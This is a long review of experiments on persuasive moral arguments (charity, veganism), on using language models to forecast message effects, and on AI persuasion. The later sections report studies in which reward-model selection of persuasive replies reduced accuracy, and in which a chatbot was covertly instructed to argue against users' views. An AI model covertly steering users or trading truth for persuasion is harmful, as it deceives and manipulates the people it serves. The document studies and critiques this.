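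Readers also said how convincing they found the text and whether it had changed their attitude or their donation. On a combined scale from −21 to +21, the trachoma argument scored 8.4 and the physics text 4.7. The other four arguments scored between 3.2 and 6.3, and none differed significantly from the physics text. Yet readers of these four donated 29% to 50% more than readers of the physics text, so relying on readers' own reports would have missed most of the effect.

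### What the better arguments had in common

*Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, by Schwitzgebel, Kirstan Brodie, Jason Nemirow and Cushman, reports two studies. The first, with 2,161 people and five preselected arguments, found that donations were about $1 higher than with a control text. It seems to be the contest's second round, so it shouldn't count as a separate replication. In the second study, 8,982 people each read one of 90 arguments submitted to the contest, and the researchers compared the arguments with each other, not with a control text.

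Before the test, the researchers had coded every argument for 20 features. A first, simple analysis compared average donations after arguments with and without each feature. These are some of the differences:

| Feature | Arguments with it | Difference in average donation |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions human evolution | 5 | +$0.55 |
| Mentions children | 27 | +$0.49 |
| Names a specific benefit that about $10 would bring | 17 | +$0.41 |
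| Stresses how much a dollar does for poor people | 36 | +$0.40 |
| Mentions the reader's own good fortune | 35 | +$0.27 |
| Appeals to experts | 27 | +$0.07 |
| Mentions religion | 9 | −$0.07 |
| Answers counterarguments | 19 | −$0.15 |
| Appeals to the reader's self-interest | 22 | −$0.30 |

The experiment randomly assigned readers to arguments but did not randomly vary the features of those arguments, such as whether they mentioned children. Features often appeared together. All five arguments about evolution, for instance, also had at least two other features associated with larger donations. The full analysis is more cautious, identifying children, specific impact and large benefits at low cost as the stronger predictors and placing the reader's good fortune among the less predictive features. To show that mentioning children causes larger donations, researchers would have to test versions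 of each argument with and without that mention.

Of the 90 arguments, the one that raised the most money was largely the one that Lindauer and colleagues had tested, with some headings in capitals and a new ending about mosquito nets. Schwitzgebel (2025) prints it in full in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*. The new ending includes the claim that even $5 "can save a life" by buying a net. One net might do so, but Lindauer and colleagues cite an estimate of about $3,340 to prevent one death from malaria, so the argument gives readers a figure that is more than 600 times too low.

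### The winner's curse

The winner's curse is the tendency of the best of many noisy results to look better than it is. Suppose each of 90 arguments has 100 readers, and individual donations have a standard deviation of $3. The chance error in each argument's average is then about 3/√100, or $0.30. The highest of 90 random errors is typically about 2.47 times that size. If every argument's true average is $3.40, the apparent winner's measured average will be about 3.40 + 2.47 × 0.30 = $4.14.

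Real differences between the arguments reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose the true averages also have a standard deviation of $0.30. The measured averages then have one of √(0.30² + 0.30²), or $0.42, and on average only half of the winner's lead is real:

| | No real differences | Real differences of $0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's measured average | $4.14 | $4.45 |
| Winner's true average | $3.40 | $3.92 |
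| Overestimate | $0.74 | $0.52 |

In the actual test, the best argument averaged $4.88 and the others about $3.40. That lead is too large to be pure luck, but the argument would probably raise less than $4.88 if the researchers tested it again.

Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the winner with one half of the data and measuring it with the other. In the example without real differences, each half has 50 readers per argument and a chance error of $0.42. The winner of the first half will look about $1.05 better than it is. In the second half it will average $3.40, give or take the usual error, because the chance error in the first half doesn't affect the second. The choice of winner is less reliable, however, because it uses only half the readers.

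The contest did something similar by retesting its five finalists on new people. Their averages rose in the second round instead of falling, perhaps because people had become more generous since the first round in April 2020, when many participants reported financial hardship. The comparison with the new control group is valid either way, but choosing a winner among the five reintroduces a small winner's curse. If all five were equally effective, the best would still score about 19 cents above their common average. The trachoma argument scored 28 cents above it, and Schwitzgebel found no significant differences between the five.

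Researchers need the same protection when they test features of arguments. If they test 20 useless features at the usual 5% threshold, one will pass on average. They can also think of a new feature after seeing which arguments did well. Schwitzgebel became interested in arguments that start from concern for someone close, such as your own child, and extend it to similar people far away. He takes this idea from the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi. An independent coder found six such arguments among the 90. Donations averaged $3.86 after these six and $3.38 after the rest, but Schwitzgebel notes that the coding came after the test.

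The six include the most successful argument of all, which averaged $4.88. If each argument had about the same number of readers, the other five averaged (6 × 3.86 − 4.88)/5, or about $3.66. Leaving out the top argument cuts the advantage from 48 cents to 28. The idea may well be right, but a fair test needs new arguments.

### Telling people that they must give

Philosophers have worried that telling people they are obliged to give might put them off. Two experiments with about 3,700 people tested this. Participants could donate some or all of their £1 in earnings to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. The control group read about British parliamentary procedure. Another group read a moral argument about global poverty, and a third read the same argument plus a sentence saying they were "morally obligated" to give.

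The argument alone raised the share of people who gave by 11 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second, and the total amount given by 52% and 43%. Adding the sentence about obligation had no detectable effect on the share or the amount. The researchers could rule out a change of more than about 10% in how often people gave, so a large backlash is unlikely, at least against one sentence at the end of a longer argument. Softer endings, such as "you should give", had no detectable effect either.

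There was weak evidence in the first experiment, but not in the second, that donors who had read the stronger sentence gave less on average. This comparison can also mislead, because the sentence may affect who gives. Suppose 50 people would give 60p each, and the sentence persuades ten others to give 10p each. The average gift falls from 60p to 52p, although the charity receives £1 more. Random assignment makes the whole groups comparable, but not necessarily the donors within them.

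### Arguments against eating animals

Coding features by hand limits researchers to the features they think of. In *AutoPersuade*, Saenger, Hinck and colleagues (2024) present a system that finds features in the text itself. They started with 93 arguments for veganism, mostly from advocacy websites, and had GPT-4 shorten and rephrase them. Another 100 arguments that GPT-4 wrote from scratch brought the total to 1,309, each roughly 280 characters long.

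In each of 1,036 survey sessions, an online worker compared five random pairs of arguments and chose the more persuasive argument in each pair. The researchers turned the choices into Bradley–Terry scores, which measure each argument's strength against the others. The 5,180 comparisons covered 1,309 arguments, so each argument appeared in only about eight. If all the arguments were equally persuasive, each would have a 1 in 256 chance of winning eight out of eight, and about five would do so by luck.

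The next step turns each argument into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system then looks for a small number of topics that explain both the embeddings and the scores. If *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of topic *j* in argument *i*, then

embedding of argument *i* ≈ Σⱼ *wᵢⱼbⱼ* and score of argument *i* ≈ Σⱼ *wᵢⱼγⱼ*.

Here *bⱼ* is the list of numbers for topic *j*, and *γⱼ* is its link to persuasiveness. The weights can't be negative, which makes the topics easier to interpret. The system chooses all these values to minimise

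α × (squared error for embeddings) + (1 − α) × (squared error for scores).

The closer α is to 1, the more the topics reflect what the arguments are about and the less they reflect whether the arguments persuade. Saenger and colleagues used α = 0.5 and ten topics, then named each topic by reading arguments with high, middling and low weights on it.

The researchers did all this with two-thirds of the arguments. For the remaining third, they kept the topics fixed, worked out each argument's weights from its embedding alone, and estimated how the weights related to the scores. A topic that had looked persuasive only because a few of its arguments happened to score well would fail this test. However, the two sets were only partly separate, because the researchers split the versions of each original argument between them, so most arguments in the second set had close variants in the first.

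These are the topics with significant effects, after adjusting for length:

| Topic | Change in score per unit of weight |
|---|---|
| Inefficient use of resources | +0.13 |
| Health benefits | +0.10 |
| Individual responsibility | +0.06 |
| Answering criticism | −0.09 |
| Morals and justifications for eating meat | −0.13 |
| Animal rights and speciesism | −0.18 |

The system predicts a new argument's score by finding how much weight the argument gives each topic and adding up the effects. Raising the weight on wasted resources by one unit and lowering the weight on animal rights by one would add 0.31 to the predicted score. Length also matters, as another 100 characters would add 0.52. Topics and length together account for 26% of the variation in scores. Much of the rest is probably noise, because each argument had few comparisons. Saenger and colleagues warn that the size of the effects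 is less reliable than their direction.

### Testing the system's advice

The researchers checked the system in three more studies with people. In the first two, they tried to improve on the best arguments. GPT-4 either combined two strong arguments or rewrote one to stress its main topic, and the researchers kept versions with high predicted scores. In the third study, GPT-4 rewrote randomly chosen arguments to say more or less about wasted resources.

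| Study | Arguments | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| 1: all types against each other | Combined | 54.0% |
| | Rewritten for emphasis | 51.8% |
| | GPT-4's own best attempts | 51.1% |
| | Best originals | 45.4% |
| 2: new against the originals they came from | Combined | 48.5% |
| | Rewritten for emphasis | 45.9% |
| 3: rewritten against original | More about wasted resources | 69.7% |
| | Less about wasted resources | 31.7% |

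The combined arguments seem to have had modest success in the first study, but they did not clearly beat what GPT-4 wrote when simply asked for its most persuasive argument (the interval for the difference runs from −5.5 to 12.1 points). The "best" originals may also have done well in the first survey partly by luck, which would make beating them less impressive. In the second study, the new arguments did no better than their sources.

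The third study is much stronger evidence, because it changes the feature instead of just observing it. GPT-4 wrote both kinds of revision, so its polished style can't explain why one kind usually won and the other usually lost. Adding a topic may also make an argument longer, which would explain part of the gap. Still, the system seems better at finding what helps an average argument than at producing an exceptional one.

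All of this concerns perceived convincingness, since nobody measured whether the workers ate less meat.

### How long the effects last

Participants in the charity experiments made their decisions during the same survey, usually right after the argument, and the researchers did not follow up on later donations. Lindauer and colleagues suggest that arguments could have longer-lasting effects than emotional appeals because they can change how people think, but leave this to further research. Donating also cost participants little, since promising to give away all of a $10 prize with a 10% chance of winning it costs $1 on average.

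A little evidence comes from university classes, described by Schwitzgebel and McVey, in which students learned philosophical arguments for charitable giving and for vegetarianism. In later questionnaires, students' attitudes to charity had hardly changed, but their attitudes to vegetarianism apparently had. The same kind of teaching may therefore have a lasting effect on attitudes to one moral question and almost none on attitudes to another.

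## Forecasting the effect of a message with simulated people

Schwitzgebel and colleagues needed 8,982 people to compare 90 arguments for charity. A language model can produce that many answers quickly and cheaply, so researchers have tried running the same kind of experiment on simulated respondents, using a model's answers in place of those from survey participants.

The method copies the design of a real experiment. Researchers write a profile for each respondent, as in persona prompting, and add the message to the prompt for some respondents but not for others. They then ask the same question of everyone:

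forecast effect = average answer with the message − average answer without it.

A model can also answer as the same person twice, once with the message and once without. This gives a value for both *Y*₁ and *Y*₀, which nobody can observe together in a real person. But both values may be wrong, and simulating more people doesn't correct them, because it only measures the model's answers more precisely.

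### A close match can miss the effect

Suppose a message raises people's average agreement that they ought to give to charity from 50 to 52 on a scale from 0 to 100. Two models simulate the experiment:

| | Without the message | With the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| Model A | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| Model B | 51 | 51 | 0 |

Model A is 10 points off in both groups but gets the effect exactly right. Model B is only 1 point off in each group and misses the effect entirely. The reason is that

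error in the effect = error with the message − error without it.

For Model A this is 10 − 10 = 0, and for Model B it is −1 − 1 = −2. An error that is the same in both groups cancels out, however large it is.

Researchers often use simulation when their only human answers come from people who haven't read the message. Judged against those answers, Model B looks ten times better.

### Seventy American experiments

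*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer, *Nature*, 2026) is the main evidence in favour of the method. Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered their plans, which makes it harder to report only favourable results. Ashokkumar and colleagues then had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans in each condition.

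GPT-4's forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects. Correlations remained high for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training cutoff, so memory of the results can't explain its accuracy. Well-known open models also did well.

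GPT-4's forecasts of effect size were much less accurate. They were around twice as large as the real effects, according to Bickley, an economist who reviewed the study for a general audience. The model's accuracy was broadly similar across demographic groups, though somewhat higher for white and Republican samples.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested forecasts of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions at once. These correlations were comparable to those of pooled experts, but lower than before. One possible reason for the drop is that a megastudy's interventions all aim at the same outcome. Across 70 separate studies, a model can get a high correlation by predicting which studies have strong effects, even if it can't rank two messages within a study. Differences between good and bad acts inflated the correlations for moral ratings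 in the same way.

Researchers can also skip the simulation and ask a model what an experiment will find. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, did this for one complex study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. GPT-3.5's forecasts correlated at only 0.07.

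### Eleven climate messages in 62 countries

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether language models that imitate people well also forecast effects well. It uses an experiment that randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 climate interventions or to a control group. One intervention told people that 99% of climate scientists agree that the planet is warming, mainly because of human activity. Another had them write to a child who would read the letter in 25 years. A third was a moral appeal to authority, purity and loyalty to one's country.

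The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, in the form of an online task that could get up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji put all three on a scale from 0 to 100. Three language models then answered as each participant, based on facts such as age, education, household appliances and political views. These are the average misses in points, with a linear regression for comparison:

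| | Individual answers | Effects, all outcomes | Effects on belief | Effects on policy support | Effects on action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.3 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 24.5 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 26.1 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Linear regression | 23.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 7.2 |

The language models predicted individuals almost as well as the regression, but their errors in predicting the effects were about twice as large. In countries where the models predicted individuals more accurately, their errors on the effects were only slightly smaller (rank correlation 0.10, confidence interval 0.01 to 0.19).

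### What the regression predicted

Li and Ji describe the regression in two ways. Their methods section says they fitted it separately to each group in the experiment. If so, fitting it required real answers from people who had received each intervention, and nobody has such answers for a new message.

In the notes to their detailed results, they say instead that they fitted the regression to demographic facts about participants pooled across all 12 groups. A regression fitted this way has no information about who received which intervention. Random assignment makes the groups demographically similar, so the regression predicts nearly the same average answer for each group, and therefore an effect close to zero.

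On this second reading, the regression's average error of 4.4 points is roughly the average size of the measured effects, and the language models did about twice as badly as a forecast of no effect for every intervention. The regression still isn't a useful forecaster, because predicting zero for every message can't help anyone choose between messages.

Chance accounts for some of the 4.4 points. Each combination of country and group has about 80 people on average (59,508 divided by 62 × 12). The regression's predictions of individual action scores were off by about 40 points on average, so the difference between two groups of 80 has a chance error of at least 40 × √(2/80), or 6.3 points. Even if no intervention had any effect on action, the measured effects would typically be about 5 points from zero. The same noise probably weakened the correlation of 0.10, since it makes the forecasts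 for some countries look bad by chance.

To improve their prompts, Li and Ji compared several on people from the control group, as researchers must when nobody has yet tested a message. The prompt that best predicted individuals' answers included the real answers of six similar people. In the full experiment, however, it increased the error in the predicted effects in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome, which noise can't explain. Claude 3 Haiku's average error for the action outcome rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

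Another prompt told the models to work out each person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before answering. It did not consistently improve predictions of individual answers, but it reduced the error in the predicted effects in 8 of 9 combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall. The problem with Models A and B therefore also occurs in real data. In two further climate experiments, the values prompt again had the lowest error for effects, even though it was the worst of the three prompts at predicting individuals in both.

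### Correct rankings with the wrong sizes

The two studies seem to disagree, but a model can rank messages perfectly and still do worse than a forecast of no effect. Suppose three messages have real effects of 1, 2 and 3 points:

| | No effect | Effects doubled | Effects tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for message 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Forecast for message 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Forecast for message 3 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
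| Average miss | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Correlation with real effects | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A forecast that doubles every real effect has the same average error as a forecast of no effect. One that triples every effect has twice that error, which is about how badly Li and Ji's models did. Their models could therefore have ranked the interventions well despite their errors, though they may not have. The correlation of 0.10 doesn't settle this either, because it is between two kinds of error across countries, whereas the 0.85 is between forecast effects and real ones.

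A charity mainly needs the ranking of the forecast effects to choose which arguments to test, but it needs their size to decide how many people to test them on. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment needs about 610 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect, and about 2,450 for a 2-point effect. An experiment planned around a forecast twice the true effect would therefore recruit only a quarter of the people needed.

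A correction that works for opinions in surveys, such as halving every forecast, may make forecasts of clicks worse. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes the opposite error, underestimation, in thousands of tests that had shown people different versions of news headlines. GPT-4o-mini predicted how often a typical user would click on each version, but its raw predictions recovered only 39% of the real effect. Halving them would have reduced that to about 20%. The two studies used different models and outcomes, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the error.

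### From opinions to actions

The experiments in the *Nature* archive are surveys, while Li and Ji also included a task with real consequences. Two of their three models made by far their largest errors on that task. Park and colleagues similarly found that detailed interviews did not improve predictions of what people did with real money in economic games.

One reason is that models overestimate how much people act on their opinions. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 among GPT-4o-mini's simulated respondents. The values prompt, which produced the most accurate effects, gave the least realistic correlation, 0.75.

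Li and Ji then rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite. For example, the message about scientific agreement now attributed climate change to natural cycles. This change reduced GPT-4o-mini's overestimate of the message's effect by 4.5 points for belief and 3.7 points for policy support, so the model was responding to the argument. Its forecasts for action changed in no consistent direction. Telling the model that habits change more slowly than opinions reduced its error for action by 2.1 points with the message about scientific agreement, but increased it by 8.1 points with a letter from one's future self.

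The letter may be hard to simulate because its effect depends on what people imagine while writing it, and the model receives only the instructions. Forecasts were more accurate for interventions about social norms, where most of the content is in the text. If so, the effect of a philosophical argument should be easier to forecast than that of an exercise in imagining oneself as a poor child's parent, though neither study tested this.

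Some results from field experiments, which take place outside surveys and laboratories, are more encouraging. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) had language models predict the outcomes of 276 of these experiments, with about 78% accuracy. They also found limits to the method, including with complex social issues. Many moral arguments are about such issues, so forecasts of their effects may be less accurate.

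Models also have trouble predicting who will respond to a message. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A main effect is an overall difference, such as a religious argument raising donations. An interaction is an effect that varies with another factor, such as the argument raising donations more among religious readers than among secular ones.

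### Other countries and larger models

Li and Ji's data give little support to the idea that geography explains the worse results in 62 countries, even though all 70 experiments in the *Nature* archive took place in the United States. Better prompts improved the imitation of individuals most in richer countries and those with more internet access, by 0.6 to 2.0 points. But none of the national characteristics they examined, including income inequality and proficiency in English, was associated with a larger improvement in the predicted effects. A fairer test would use the same messages, outcomes and model in several countries, with enough people in each to measure small effects.

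The models are another possible explanation. Li and Ji used small, inexpensive ones from 2024 and 2025 without fine-tuning, and acknowledge that larger or newer models might do better. GPT-4 is older but was OpenAI's most capable model when it came out. Neither study covers the much stronger models of late 2026, so the 9-point errors are a reason for caution about checking by realism, not an estimate of what current models can do.

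### Training on past experiments

General language models learn about persuasion mostly from ordinary text, which seldom shows how the same people would have answered without a message. Experiments provide that comparison. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments into a dataset called SocSci210. They used it to fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model from Alibaba.

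Training on individual answers, not just each study's average result, lets the model learn how answers vary within groups as well as between them. On studies left entirely out of training, the fine-tuned model's predictions were 36% closer to the distribution of people's answers than the original model's. The improvement reported in an earlier version of the research was 26%.

This improvement in realism doesn't show whether the model forecasts effects better. Suppose fine-tuning reduces a model's error from 10 points to 6 with the message, and from 10 to 5 without it. The simulated answers in both groups are now much closer to people's, but the error in the effect has risen from 0 to 1 point. Fine-tuning could equally improve the forecast. To find out, researchers have to compare forecast effects with real ones in the studies the model has not seen.

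### Mixing real and simulated participants

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two ways to get valid conclusions from simulations. Researchers can try to make simulated answers interchangeable with people's, or they can recruit some people and use their answers to correct the model's. The first approach may be good enough for exploring ideas, but only the second offers statistical guarantees, which still depend on assumptions about the data.

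The correction is the one used in prediction-powered inference, applied to real people from both groups. Let a person's "miss" be their real answer minus the model's forecast for them. Then

corrected effect = forecast effect + average miss with the message − average miss without it.

For Model B, the average misses are +1 and −1, so the corrected effect is 0 + 1 − (−1) = 2. For Model A, it is also 2 + (−10) − (−10) = 2. The corrected effect is right on average, whichever model the researchers use.

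A poor model can still make the result less precise. Suppose forecasts vary as much as people's answers and correlate with them at *r* within each group. The variance of the misses is then 2(1 − *r*) times the variance of the answers. At *r* = 0.20, that is 1.6, so adding the model makes the experiment worse. Researchers can avoid this by multiplying the forecasts by *r* first, which reduces the figure to 1 − *r*², the same limit as for a single average. With unlimited simulated respondents, these are the numbers of real people needed to match an ordinary experiment with 1,000:

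| Correlation within each group | Forecasts used as they are | Forecasts multiplied by *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1,600 | 960 |
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 750 |
| 0.70 | 600 | 510 |

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when several corrections of this kind improve precision, including some that adjust the forecasts separately in each group. Their software helps researchers choose a correction and divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions. They treat the predictions as an addition to human data, since they consider simulated respondents too unreliable to replace people.

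Individual accuracy matters in this design, even though it is a poor guide to whether a purely simulated effect is right. The human answers remove the model's bias, and the better the model distinguishes one person from another, the fewer participants are needed. But an ordinary regression can use demographic facts in the same way. In Li and Ji's data, it predicted individuals slightly better than the language models did, so adding a language model probably wouldn't have reduced the number of participants by much.

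This correction also requires people to read every message, which is expensive when there are hundreds of candidates. Researchers can instead use a model to choose a few messages, then test those on people to measure their real effects. Suppose 100 messages raise agreement by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point across messages. If the model's forecasts have a correlation of *r* with the real effects, its top choice will raise agreement by about 2 + 2.51*r* points on average. That is 3.0 points at *r* = 0.40 and 4.1 at *r* = 0.85, compared with 2 for a message picked at random. Even a mediocre ranking is therefore useful for choosing which messages to test.

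Human forecasters can also help with the first step. Bickley notes that in the *Nature* study, combined forecasts from GPT-4 and people were more accurate than either alone. Bickley also warns that companies can change or withdraw their models without notice, so researchers who have measured a model's accuracy on past messages may have to measure it again before using the model on new ones.

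## Choosing the most persuasive reply, and when it becomes manipulation

A program can use predictions of persuasiveness to choose its replies. At each turn of a conversation, it drafts several replies. A reward model, which is trained to score outputs, estimates how far each draft would shift the reader's opinion, and the program sends only the draft with the highest score.

### What the selection adds

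Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this as part of three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing a political issue with a language model. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict changes of opinion from the dialogue so far, then had it choose among 12 or 20 drafts at each turn.

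As with choosing which messages to test on people, the gain depends on how much the drafts differ in effect and how well the reward model ranks them. If the drafts' effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and the model's scores correlate with those effects at 0.4, choosing from 12 drafts adds about 0.65 points per reply and choosing from 20 adds about 0.75, so extra drafts soon add too little to be worth generating. If the drafts are nearly identical, even a perfect reward model gains almost nothing.

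Selection helped open models much more than models from leading developers. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the developers' models give more consistent replies, which would leave the reward model less to choose between. These are the gains from selection and from other changes, in points on the 100-point scale:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Reward model, with open models | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
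| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Reward model, with leading developers' models | 0.63 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive past conversations | 0.26 (may be chance) |

The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points. Choosing the most persuasive reply raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone without access to the largest models could therefore build a persuasive system. Telling models to reframe an issue in terms of the listener's moral values worked less well than telling them to be as persuasive as possible.

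The reward model predicted changes of opinion, not accuracy, and with open models it reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The instruction to use facts and evidence reduced accuracy more. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

However, false claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness rose with the total number of claims, so the errors may be a by-product of packing more claims into a conversation. If so, a program could discard false drafts before choosing a reply and lose little persuasiveness.

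### Tailoring the reply to one person

The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the comparisons that weren't ties when it had these details, but did not clearly differ from a human without them. Human opponents were not detectably more persuasive when they had the same details.

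*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat a generic message. In two studies with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 discussed immigration or teachers expressing political views in class. It sent a generic message, sent a tailored one, argued over six turns, or interviewed people about their own reasons for changing their minds. All four approaches moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points.

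These results are compatible if tailoring usually helps a little. Argyle and colleagues designed their studies to detect differences of 2 points or more, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43 points. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates for each type of opponent, and their direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without personal details was only just significant (*P* = 0.04). The much larger 2025 experiments found no gain above 1 point from any method of personalisation.

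### Debate champions, canvassers and a covert chatbot

Until recently, AI seemed about as persuasive as people. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies available by May 2025 and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations between AI and human persuaders. Several of those studies used GPT-3, and few of the human persuaders were experts.

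Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, chose much stronger opponents. Their debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters picked the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. These are the effects on opinion, compared with a conversation about something non-political:

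| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but the AI remained more persuasive. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods, and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

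The AI also beat professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

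People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation on the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead recruited 3,160 people to use a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

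The covert arguments moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7). The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the covert arguments and 0.36 for the open conversation.

Lack of exposure explains only part of this difference. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the topic, but after adjusting for that, Velez and colleagues still estimated an effect of just 0.068 among people the chatbot reached. The covert remarks were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Timing matters too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert remark might have been weeks old. The covert effect was 0.099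 among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey.

The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it. A company that made its chatbot argue harder to get a larger effect would probably make this problem worse.

### What makes influence manipulative

A message can use a persuasive technique without being manipulative. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, found at least one such technique in 7,654 of 7,657 chatbot replies in simulated everyday conversations. The most common was an appeal to logic, and giving someone a reason is normally a way of respecting their judgement.

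Consider an invented charity whose chatbot is talking to someone unsure whether they ought to pay for eye operations abroad. An operation costs $50, and one patient in three needs a second one. The program has three drafts:

| Draft | Predicted rise in agreement |
|---|---|
| A: gives the cost and the repeat rate, then asks what the reader would pay for their own child's sight | 3.1 points |
| B: gives the cost but leaves out the repeat rate | 3.4 points |
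| C: claims that an operation costs $5 | 3.9 points |

Some accounts define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Cass Sunstein's *The Ethics of Influence* (2016) defends a version in which influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect. This definition works well for subliminal images but doesn't fit the charity's drafts well, because all three give the reader something to reason about. Even the lie in C works by giving the reader a false premise, from which they may reason well. A defender could call C deception and treat that as a separate wrong, but B would still be hard to classify.

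Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) instead treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that are faulty by the manipulator's own standards. C is manipulative if the charity knows the real price. B is manipulative if the charity leaves out the repeat rate to make readers overestimate what $50 achieves, but not if it thinks the detail is unimportant. A is acceptable if the charity believes the comparison with one's own child helps readers see how much blindness matters.

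This account is harder to apply to an automated system, because a reward model has no standards of its own to violate and the charity's staff may never have read draft C. One can still ask what the staff intended when they set up the program, but a false claim could reach the reader even if nobody meant to trick them.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) take a third approach in *Online Manipulation*, defining manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in people's decision-making. B and C both depend on the reader not noticing something. In A the argument is in plain view, but the reader doesn't know that a program picked it for its effect. That alone exploits no weakness, but it would if the program had learned that this reader gives impulsively late at night and had waited until then. The main difficulty for this account is that some manipulation is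 obvious, such as a relative's guilt trip that everyone recognises.

| Draft | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Covert influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: true and complete | No | No, if the charity thinks the argument deserves its weight | Only if the hidden selection exploits a weakness |
| B: true but one-sided | Not clearly | Yes, if the omission is meant to mislead | Yes, if readers are unlikely to notice the gap |
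| C: false | No | Yes, if the charity knows it is false | Yes |

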